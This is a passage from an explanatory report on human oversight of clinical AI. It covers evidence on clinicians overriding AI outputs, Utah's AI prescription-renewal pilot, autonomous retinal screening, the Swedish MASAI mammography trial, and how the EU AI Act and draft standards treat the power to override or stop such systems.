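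In a survey by Sermo, a social network for doctors, 99% of respondents agreed with the AMA that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The survey measured opinions about who should decide, so it isn't evidence about who decides better.

### What test cases leave out

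The dispute was partly about whether AI does as well with real patients as with written cases. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often do better than doctors when somebody has already selected the facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But patients often don't know which facts matter. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI was substantially worse at diagnosis when lay people described the case than when it received a prepared summary.

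Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They object that the lay people in the Oxford study were intermediaries passing on a written case, not patients. One read that a headache was the worst of the patient's life but told the AI only that it was bad. They also point to AMIE, a Google system. Expert physicians rated it better than doctors at drawing out a patient's complaints, by 97% to 50%, although the patients in that study were actors.

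Their best example is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI interviewed each patient online and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendation then saw the patient. On average, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This comes much closer to testing human review than the written cases do, though the physicians may not always have read the AI's recommendations.

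Some tests have also used real records instead of tidy summaries. ČT24's *AI předčila lidské lékaře, diagnózu v praxi určila mnohem lépe, ukázal výzkum* describes a study in *Science* that used the unedited records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. With only the information available at triage, the AI identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and outperformed the doctors it was compared with. However, it worked only from what staff had written down. The AI was from OpenAI's o1 series, according to TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, and current models are considerably stronger.

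That limitation affects two of the rates in the formula. Written cases usually omit faulty data and irrelevant details, so *e* may be higher on a ward than in the test. They also give the doctor and the AI the same facts, while a nurse at the bedside may have information that the software lacks, as Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. So *h* may also be higher on a ward. Both effects would make overriding more useful in practice than in the experiments.

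But volunteers in an experiment don't have eleven patients or a manager who treats the AI's output as objective, and those pressures lower *h*. The comparison can also be unfair to doctors. Medical Economics describes a test in which a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

Clinicians' stories don't show whether overriding improves decisions either. Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant, recalls in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* several occasions in a neurological intensive care unit when all the data indicated that a patient was unchanged. She says that acting on instinct changed the outcome each time. Such cases are examples of *h*. To know whether following instinct improves care overall, one would also need to count the times it was wrong, which are easier to forget.

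A more accurate decision may not leave the patient any healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. Decision support based on a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. Emanuel and colleagues cite a trial that measured something closer to patients' health, the time taken to reach the best insulin dose. According to Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI took a median of 15 days, while those under standard care took more than 56.

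AMA and DiMe's *Phase 1 Landscape Report* concludes that AI's test results do not consistently hold in real clinical settings. That is a reason to measure *e*, *h* and *f* in the hospital that uses the tool, rather than to assume that human review will compensate for any drop in performance.

### Overriding less often

The evidence against overriding is mostly about people who review every case. Errors tend to cluster, so a hospital can do much better by limiting where staff intervene.

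Suppose again that a system gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and that all 20 errors fall among 50 patients with missing or doubtful data. A reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overturns 5% of right ones raises the number of errors from 20 to 57 if she reviews every case. If she reviews only those 50 patients, she fixes 12 errors and introduces one or two, so about 10 remain. Real errors would be less concentrated, but the example shows that whether a reviewer reduces errors or adds to them can depend on which cases she reviews.

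The error rate can also change suddenly. If a faulty laboratory feed attaches results to the wrong patients, a system that is normally 98% accurate may be wrong about most of them until somebody notices. The power to stop the system is then valuable, even if nobody uses it for years. Average accuracy on normal days would not show this benefit.

Someone who thinks oversight requires the ability to override can therefore accept that doctors override badly and still want them to have that power, just as train passengers should have an emergency brake but rarely use it. It is harder to argue that more overriding means better oversight. Where most overrides are wrong, a hospital that measured its oversight by how often staff disagreed with the software would be rewarding harmful decisions.

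The findings are a bigger problem for anyone who defines oversight as case-by-case overriding on the grounds that it reduces harm. If reviewing a very accurate tool's outputs one by one makes care worse, then under that definition a hospital must either harm patients or have no oversight. Defining oversight as some power over the outcome avoids this, because changing a threshold or withdrawing a tool also counts, and neither requires a doctor to judge an individual patient better than the software does.

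A hospital could let bedside staff override an accurate tool only for listed reasons, such as a result that belongs to another patient, and send other disagreements to a second clinician when time allows. The list would inevitably omit some unforeseen problem, so nurses would also need to be allowed to act on problems that aren't listed.

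## Whether there can be oversight when no clinician reviews the case

A rule that lets bedside staff override software only for listed reasons still requires someone at the bedside. Some systems act before any clinician reviews the case, or without any review at all. Any oversight then has to come mainly from people who monitor the system as a whole.

Those people may have *system-level* power, meaning they can suspend or withdraw the software, narrow the cases it handles, or change the threshold at which it acts, as a committee does when it raises a sepsis threshold. *Case-level* power is the ability to change a decision about one patient before it takes effect, as a nurse does when dismissing an alert.

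### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions. The state has waived some licensing rules for the pilot under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the agreement is titled a draft, both sides signed it.

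A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, new illnesses, allergies and other medicines. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of 192 drugs it could renew ranged from vitamin E to blood thinners.

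Under the agreement, doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | Renewals that doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| Two | Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

In October, doctors still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. So in this well-known example of autonomous prescribing, a doctor has so far been able to override the AI in every case.

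The state cited that override when doctors objected. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was reviewing every renewal. The department added that the state kept "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". In phase two, physicians will still review every renewal, but only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy.

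Most of the medical objections are to the later phases. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. A blood thinner that was safe in spring can be dangerous by autumn if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The AMA warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". In a letter, the American College of Physicians opposed renewals without a physician's review and accountability at the time of the decision, which a later audit could not provide.

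### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises five months of results that Utah published in May. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals and escalated 280 cases to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of the recommendations and wanted more information on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and thought most were fine, leaving about 22 that neither doctor would approve on the information available. Doctors considered 87 of the 280 escalations overcautious.

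If the second doctors were right, most of the first doctors' objections were unnecessary, which fits the evidence that people often overturn good outputs. But the second doctors reviewed only the disputed renewals. If they had also reviewed the 655 that the first doctors approved, they might have found some bad ones.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, neither the AI nor the doctor reviewing her case would have known about them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require that the AI have access to the patient's health record. A later slide deck for the licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, lists better record requirements and an independent evaluation among the changes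 to the pilot.

How Utah counts agreement between software and doctors could determine when doctors stop checking first. The state has since approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to new patients. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla must reach 95% agreement with its reviewing physicians, and miss no case that requires immediate escalation, before it can move to the next phase. Under the same 95% threshold, Doctronic would fail if only the first doctors' verdicts counted (91%) but pass if approval by either doctor were enough (97%).

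### When doctors review renewals afterwards

In phases two and three, some power over individual cases remains, because the patient can still ask for a doctor during the renewal process and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one. The pharmacist will know from a label required by the agreement that an AI issued the renewal, but may not know what the patient told the AI. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not learn of the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic sends renewals to the shared prescription database but does not alert that doctor.

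The monthly samples in phase three will be more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a fault affects 10 of them. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including any of the 10, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. By the time the sample is reviewed, a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken most of the pills. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but Doctronic may not learn of a patient who bleeds and goes to an emergency department where the staff don't know the company was involved.

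The state has real power over the system. It can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and it has already shortened the drug list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were dropped, although other accounts give different numbers.

Doctronic also has system-level power. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been overcautious. That would avoid some of the 87 needless escalations, but it could also prevent some of the 193 that doctors thought were right. The state said in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that it was not rushing to reduce overcaution. In the same article, the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello warns that changes vendors make to a tool after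 its adoption may get less scrutiny than the tool got at the start.

It is less clear who would pay for a harmful renewal. The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, and company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that a malpractice policy covers the AI. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, a problem Mello raised in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's slides list an update to the terms "to clarify liability". Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a renewal.

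Utah will not discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. This makes them less likely to end up in a moral crumple zone, but it doesn't stop a patient from suing them.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Autonomous AI has a longer record in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then recommends a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to read the photographs.

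In the trial behind the authorisation (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018), the software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and wrongly refer about 84 of the other 900.

The clinic's doctor can refer a patient whatever the result, so she can override the software. But a family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph will seldom have a reason to do so unless the patient reports a symptom such as blurred vision, so this power does little to catch the 13 missed cases. Repeat screening helps more, because the disease usually progresses slowly and the software or a specialist may catch it the following year.

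The developer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors, as AMA policy says developers of autonomous systems must. Accountability is most convincing in this form because the company that pays for the errors can also correct the software. But the company has to find out about the errors first, and it may never learn of a patient whose disease is discovered at another clinic two years later.

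### Paying for analyses that no physician makes

Retinal screening is also the AMA's example of an autonomous service in the codes that American providers use to bill for care. The AMA sorts AI services into three classes, which an alert in the National Law Review sets out:

| Class | What the software does | Must a clinician interpret the output? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Provides relevant data, such as a result "suggestive of" a condition | Yes | Assessing the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram |
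| Augmentative | Produces a clinically meaningful measurement | Sometimes | Estimating blood flow in the heart's arteries |
| Autonomous | Draws a conclusion, as a diagnosis or intervention | No | Retinal imaging |

These classes describe how much of the clinical work the software does, not whether anyone oversees it. The alert warns that the law may require human oversight even for a service in the autonomous class.

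In 2026, the American Medical Association proposed a billing framework for "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses". Hospitals could use it to charge for software that interprets scans, laboratory results or heart rhythms without a physician doing the analysis. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has separately proposed a payment category for clinical software that would include retinal imaging.

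Nursing organisations oppose the AMA's proposal because hospitals include nursing in the room charge instead of billing for it. One analysis of a large academic hospital found 158,475 billable items and no inpatient nursing charges. Rebecca Love, who founded the Commission for Nurse Reimbursement, argues that money will go to whatever appears on the bill, so nursing will look like a cost and algorithms like income. Critics add that nurses turn clinical data into "medically actionable outputs" on every shift.

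This argument is mainly about pay, but it is also relevant to oversight. Nurses respond to the software's alerts, carry out its recommendations and watch what happens to the patient. A hospital that can bill for each analysis but not for the nurse who checks on the patient has a financial reason to run more analyses but not to employ more nurses.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to decide how many radiologists read each screening mammogram. Normally, two radiologists there read every one. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores.

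More than 105,000 women took part. Results published in 2025 in *The Lancet Digital Health* showed that radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the group with standard reading. The false-positive rate was slightly higher in the AI group, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

A further report in *The Lancet* in January 2026 gave the rate of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and include some that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse.

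In MASAI, a radiologist could override the software's assessment of any mammogram, so the trial does not show that screening is safe without a human reader. But the software alone decided whether a mammogram got a second reader. To judge whether that was a good rule, which no radiologist could have done from a single mammogram, researchers compared two large groups and waited two years for the missed cancers to appear. Sweden's no-fault insurance can compensate a patient for avoidable injury without a finding that the radiologist was negligent.

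### Delegating only some cases

A hospital could let the AI decide only the cases that meet set criteria, instead of having a clinician read every case or none. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes handling each case in one of three ways: the AI decides alone, a clinician decides alone, or a clinician decides after seeing the AI's prediction and the reasons for it.

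Earlier schemes relied mostly on the AI's confidence in its answer. One improved on unaided radiologists by 2.6% in sensitivity (the share of diseased patients correctly identified) and 1.0% in specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly identified). Jia and colleagues think confidence is not enough by itself, because neural networks are often confident when they are wrong. They would also consider the type of task, the patient's history, the stakes of the decision, and where the AI and humans each tend to make mistakes. They think image analysis suits delegation better than intensive care, where patients' conditions change quickly.

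Their example is COBIx, a tool that examines biopsies from the large bowel. These biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples laboratories receive, and 30–40% of the biopsies are normal. COBIx handles only slides from adults with one kind of stain, and it first checks that a slide is fit to analyse. Under the proposal, COBIx could report some normal biopsies by itself, while pathologists would see abnormal ones even when it was confident. A pathologist would decide without COBIx when the slide was outside its scope or the patient's history made a "normal" result unreliable.

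This applies the earlier point about clustered errors, since pathologists would spend their time where they are most likely to help. But the AI's own output helps determine how critical a case seems. If the AI confidently labels a cancer normal, the case will seem low-stakes. This is the most serious error the AI can make, and also the one most likely to reach the patient without a pathologist seeing it. A laboratory would therefore need to have pathologists re-read a sample of the "normal" slides and to trace patients who later turned out to have cancer.

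### Whether power over the system is enough

| System | Who sees the case first | Who can stop the decision in time | Who can change the system | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, phase one | Doctronic's doctor | That doctor | Doctronic and the state | Doctronic, but untested in court |
| Utah, phase three | Pharmacist, with limited information | Pharmacist or patient, by asking for a doctor | Doctronic and the state | Doctronic, but untested in court |
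| Retinal screening | Nobody reads the photographs | Clinic's doctor, by referring anyway | Developer, clinic and FDA | Developer |
| MASAI | One or two radiologists | The radiologists | The screening programme | No-fault insurance compensates patients |
| COBIx, AI-only cases (proposed) | Nobody | Nobody, unless another doctor has doubts | Laboratory and developer | Not settled |

If oversight strictly requires the ability to override, MASAI and phase one in Utah clearly have it. Phase three in Utah and retinal screening have it only in a weak sense, because somebody could intervene but will rarely know when to. COBIx's AI-only cases would have no oversight.

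The information answer gives a more mixed result, because the people running these systems can know a great deal about error rates but don't know the particular patient. MASAI's researchers, for example, knew more about error rates than any radiologist could. Not knowing the patient rules out oversight if oversight means judging each output, but it matters less if oversight means judging whether the system is fit to use.

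If oversight means accountability, retinal screening has the strongest claim to it, because the developer has accepted liability in advance. Sweden's insurance compensates patients reliably, but paying claims is not the same as supervising the software. Utah falls in between, since Doctronic must report to the state but its liability to patients is untested.

Someone who thinks override is necessary may accept system-level power instead, depending on why she thinks so. If she thinks oversight must be able to reduce harm, system-level power is enough, because a regulator who removes a dangerous drug from the list reduces harm. Sterz and colleagues' broad notion of causal power covers this. But she won't be satisfied by any amount of power over later decisions if she thinks every patient is owed a person who could have prevented the mistake in that patient's own case.

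Even on the broader view, system-level power does little good if the harm happens before anyone learns of the error. A patient with the wrong acne cream may have red skin until the weekly review, and a missed case of early retinopathy may do little damage in a year. But a patient with a new ulcer can bleed dangerously within days of starting another month of blood thinners. Utah could therefore let doctors review most renewals afterwards but still require them to check first for the few drugs where a month is too long to wait.

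## Why laws and standards have not settled the question

A rule that makes doctors check blood thinners beforehand and most other drugs afterwards gives humans more power where the danger is greater. The EU's AI Act, which seems the law most likely to settle whether oversight requires the power to override, takes a similar approach to all the systems it classes as high-risk. Its Article 14 explicitly mentions overriding, but the Act doesn't specify when an overseer must be able to override, and the guidelines and standards that could do so are unfinished.

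### The five points of Article 14

High-risk systems include software for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. They also include AI in certain regulated products that an outside body must assess. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) notes that medical devices can fall into this second group, so a sepsis alert might too.

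Article 14 is mostly about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's site, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
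- (b) stay aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or otherwise disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or stop it in a safe state.

Points (a) to (c) concern understanding, and points (d) and (e) concern power. None of the five requires anyone to answer for the outcome, so accountability has to come from elsewhere, such as the Act's record-keeping rules and penalties.

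Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), sorts the points slightly differently in a non-binding guide. It groups automation bias with the two points about power because all three concern a person's autonomy from the system. This makes sense, since a nurse who accepts every alert without thinking never uses the power she has. AESIA suggests finding such people with a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether its users notice.

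The word "or" makes point (d) ambiguous. If a law requires hotels to enable guests to pay by card or cash, it may mean that guests must have the choice, or that a hotel can comply by accepting only cards. Similarly, point (d) may require the provider to enable all three of disregarding, overriding and reversing, or only one of them.

The ambiguity matters a good deal for software that orders blood tests by itself, but hardly at all for a sepsis alert that only gives advice, because disregarding the alert is enough.

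The phrase "in any particular situation" seems to call for power over individual cases, which a committee that adjusts next month's threshold does not have.

### What "as appropriate and proportionate" does

The qualification applies to all five points. It could affect only how fully a provider must meet each one, so that a provider always has to offer some way to override but can make it simpler when less is at stake. Or it could let a provider leave out any point that doesn't suit the system.

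In an analysis of the Act's provisionally agreed text, completed in April 2024, Griesel and Matschak complain that the text doesn't explain terms such as "appropriate" and "proportionate". They argue that providers should have little leeway, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. They also infer that the requirements should rise with a system's autonomy, since the Act ties oversight measures to the risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

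As a system does more by itself, it needs more oversight, but it becomes harder for a person to step in before each action.

AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump illustrates this. A faulty sensor misreads the patient's blood, the AI proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. AESIA uses the example to show why oversight is needed, and writes that points (d) and (e) "absolutely determine the level of human oversight". Yet it accepts that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. A doctor could hardly approve every dose from a pump the patient uses daily.

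AESIA demands stricter checks and governance where people can exercise less oversight. For the pump, doctors would receive information on whether the doses are working, and a team with medical and technical members would manage the risks. This resembles system-level power. The guide therefore measures oversight by the power to override, but allows for systems in which nobody can use that power on each decision.

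The stop button in point (e) raises a similar problem. During negotiations, the European Parliament proposed an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The final text omits this exception and requires only that the system halt "in a safe state". Griesel and Matschak find the omission hard to understand, because switching off the software that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal. A provider could design a halt that sounds an alarm and hands monitoring over to a nurse, or argue that a stop button isn't appropriate for that system.

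Negotiators also softened the requirement to understand the system. The Commission's first proposal would have required overseers to "fully" understand the system's capacities and limitations. The Parliament preferred a sufficient understanding, and the final text requires a proper understanding of the *relevant* capacities and limitations. This is closer to what clinicians can realistically learn, such as how often a sepsis alert is wrong and for which patients.

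### What Article 26 adds

A provider can build a "dismiss" button, but the hospital, as the deployer, decides whether a nurse may press it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

On the protocol ward, the nurse has to start treatment after every alert. Suppose the software lets her dismiss alerts, but the hospital forbids it. The provider may have satisfied point (d), since its design allows her to reject the output. If the hospital had assigned oversight to her, it would probably breach Article 26, because she lacks the authority to do the job.

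The hospital might instead name as overseer the doctor she has to call. Griesel and Matschak point out that the Act does not specify who should oversee a system, how many qualified people a deployer needs, or whether it can give the task to outsiders. The Act does require overseers to be *natural persons*, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal entities, so although a hospital can pay damages for an error, it can only oversee software through people.

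The Act also doesn't clearly guarantee the overseer enough time. The Parliament wanted deployers to ensure that overseers had "the necessary resources" to supervise the system effectively, but the negotiators settled on "necessary support". A nurse with eleven patients might argue that support includes adequate staffing, while the hospital might argue that a training course and a number to call are enough.

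The deployer also depends on the provider's design. If the provider leaves out a way to cancel automatic orders, the hospital cannot easily add one, whatever authority it gives its staff. Griesel and Matschak therefore want providers to fit their oversight measures to the competence they expect users to have. They think the Act is too weak because providers need only give "due consideration" to users' knowledge and training.

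### Whether the Act makes override mandatory

On the stricter reading, Article 14 requires providers to enable people to do all five things, including overriding, and proportionality affects only how providers do this. Griesel and Matschak describe the requirements as a minimum, although providers can choose the specific tools. The Commission's online summary also supports this reading, since it lists overriding among the things humans "must be able to" do. But the summary isn't legally binding, and it leaves out the words "as appropriate and proportionate" that cause the difficulty.

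The looser reading gives those words more weight. If lawmakers had wanted every overseer of every high-risk system to be able to override it, they could have required that. They did set a firm rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even there, lawmakers can waive the double check for uses such as policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

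The rule for biometric systems shows that the legislators could require a human in the loop, but they did not do so for high-risk systems in general. The Commission's 2020 White Paper had suggested that an output might take effect only after human review, but Griesel and Matschak note that the later proposals did not make this a general requirement. They add that the law leaves open whether people must oversee a system in real time.

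Under the looser reading, the provider of an autonomous eye-screening tool could argue that a family doctor gains little from an override because she can't interpret the photograph. The provider might say that a proportionate arrangement would have specialists monitor the tool's error rates and withdraw it if the rates rise.

The stricter reading is more convincing if "override" means any power over the outcome. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risk, and people cannot reduce a risk if nothing they do has any effect. The argument is weaker if "override" means replacing an individual output with a different decision, because the Act lists that as one of several actions, and a provider might be able to show that another protects people equally well.

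Override in this strict sense is therefore probably the normal expectation for software that acts by itself, but not an unconditional duty. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the law authoritatively, and it is unlikely to hear a case soon because providers do not yet have to comply.

### Draft guidelines and postponed duties

In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reports that human involvement does not remove a system from the high-risk category under the draft. Having a person check the output doesn't change what the software is for or where people use it. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason the law should not apply.

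American law treats some decision support software in the opposite way. A clinician's ability to review the basis for the software's advice can help exempt it from device regulation. Under AMIA's positions, a clinician can make a tool count as lower-risk even if they click through every alert. The Commission's approach avoids this problem.

But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not explain what the clinician must be able to do. They cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the requirements. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Even in final form, the guidelines would not be binding.

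Legislators postponed the requirements through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for listed uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* gives medical devices as an example of such a product. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

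The delay may last longer for software that hospitals already use. According to the draft guidelines, the Act generally covers systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An older sepsis tool in a private hospital could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years if its developer did not significantly change the design.

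### The draft European standard

Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act sets broad requirements and leaves the detail to *harmonised standards*. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. A provider can comply in another way, but then has to justify its own solution.

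In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

The standards bodies moved human oversight between parts of a planned standard as they reorganised their drafts. In February 2026, the first part covered it along with logging and transparency, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In March, Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), listed a third part that covered both transparency and human oversight. By July, human oversight had its own draft part, prEN 18229-3.

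Germany's standards institute, DIN, published its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August. Its contents list has separate clauses for disregard, override and reverse under requirements for "intervention functions", whereas Article 14 combines the three in a single point. A fourth clause covers moving the system to a safe state.

The draft also divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Some checks after the event therefore count as human oversight under the draft. Sterz and colleagues, by contrast, do not regard monitoring a system's performance as oversight in itself. UK data protection guidance also differs from the draft, since occasional spot checks do not count as human involvement in a decision, although that guidance covers a narrower question.

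Another clause deals with the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The title shows that the drafters expect some systems to act too fast for a person to step in, but it does not show what the standard requires in such cases. A standard could let the provider rely on other safeguards or require it to slow the system down. The titles of the four intervention clauses also do not show whether every system needs all four functions.

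Other clauses address practical problems in using such powers. They cover the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and limits on the risk that remains when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. A standard that handled these well could help the nurse more than another button would.

The German comment period ended on 7 October. When the European Parliament's research service updated its briefing two weeks later, the only published harmonised standard for high-risk AI covered quality management. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

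National standards bodies vote and comment on the draft in a Europe-wide enquiry. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive result can skip the usual final vote, in which case they will deal with the comments in the next version. A hospital association could therefore submit a sound objection to the clause on overriding before the deadline and still see the first edition published unchanged.

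A negative vote would delay publication but not necessarily prevent it. The draft on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, but CEN and CENELEC still published the standard later that year.

After a standard is published, the European Commission has to check whether it accurately reflects the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has approved it and it is listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that followed prEN 18229-3 today might be well prepared, but it could not rely on the draft for legal protection.

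### The international guidance

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, are preparing separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. ETUC describes it as guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems". This one-line description covers both control, which suggests power, and monitoring, which suggests information, but leaves unclear whether oversight needs both.

Balloting on the draft ended in February 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development in July. Even when complete, it will offer guidance rather than requirements, so companies can adopt its vocabulary without having to build any particular control.

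### Different parties, different duties

The question may remain unsettled partly because the texts address different parties. The table compares the AI Act and the two draft standards with three instruments discussed earlier.

| Instrument | Party bound | Power | Information | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Disregard, override, reverse and stop, as appropriate and proportionate | Understand limits and interpret output | Not covered in this article |
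| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Overseers have the necessary authority | Overseers have competence and training | Deployer assigns overseers and keeps logs |
| prEN 18229-3 | Nobody; voluntary draft, mainly for providers | Separate clauses on four kinds of intervention | Clauses on interpreting output and training material | Clauses on documentation |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Nobody; draft guidance | "Human control" | "Monitoring" | Not part of its stated purpose |
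| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation responsible for the decision | Reviewer can change the decision | Reviewer considers the relevant data | Person affected can contest the decision |
| Cures Act criteria, as the FDA reads them | Developer seeking an exemption | Clinician makes the decision | Clinician can review the basis for the advice | Not covered |
| California's AB 1979 | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices | Clinician keeps the ability to exercise judgment | Not covered | Mainly licensing boards and existing remedies |

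Laws on oversight differ in large part because they bind different parties. A software company can supply error rates and a cancel button, while a hospital can supply staff, training and permission to disagree. A law that binds only one of them naturally leaves out what the other controls. California, for example, has one law that protects clinicians' judgment and another that requires developers to provide information.

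But texts addressed to the same party also differ. Article 14 and the FDA's guidance are both mainly for software developers, yet Article 14 lists several powers, while the FDA concentrates on whether a clinician can review the advice. They differ because the American exemption is only for advice that a clinician is already free to decline, whereas the AI Act also covers systems that act by themselves.

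### Advice and action

People use "override" both for ignoring advice and for cancelling something the software has already done, which causes some of the apparent disagreement.

If this were the whole explanation, texts about the same kind of software should agree. Those about software that gives advice nearly do. The American exemption, the AMA's policies and AB 1979 all leave the clinician free to decide, though they protect that freedom in different ways.

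Agreement is much weaker for software that acts. Under the AMA's standing policy, a physician should generally be able to intervene or override, while its October framework allows for institutional oversight. Utah plans to replace review of renewals before they take effect with review of a monthly sample afterwards. The people behind these arrangements understand the difference between advice and action but disagree about whether control over the system can replace control over each case, so clearer vocabulary alone won't settle the question.

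The draft European standard may test this explanation. Its separate clauses could remove much of the confusion about what the four acts involve, but providers would still need to know which acts a particular system must allow and whether retrospective review can ever be enough by itself.

### Choices left for later

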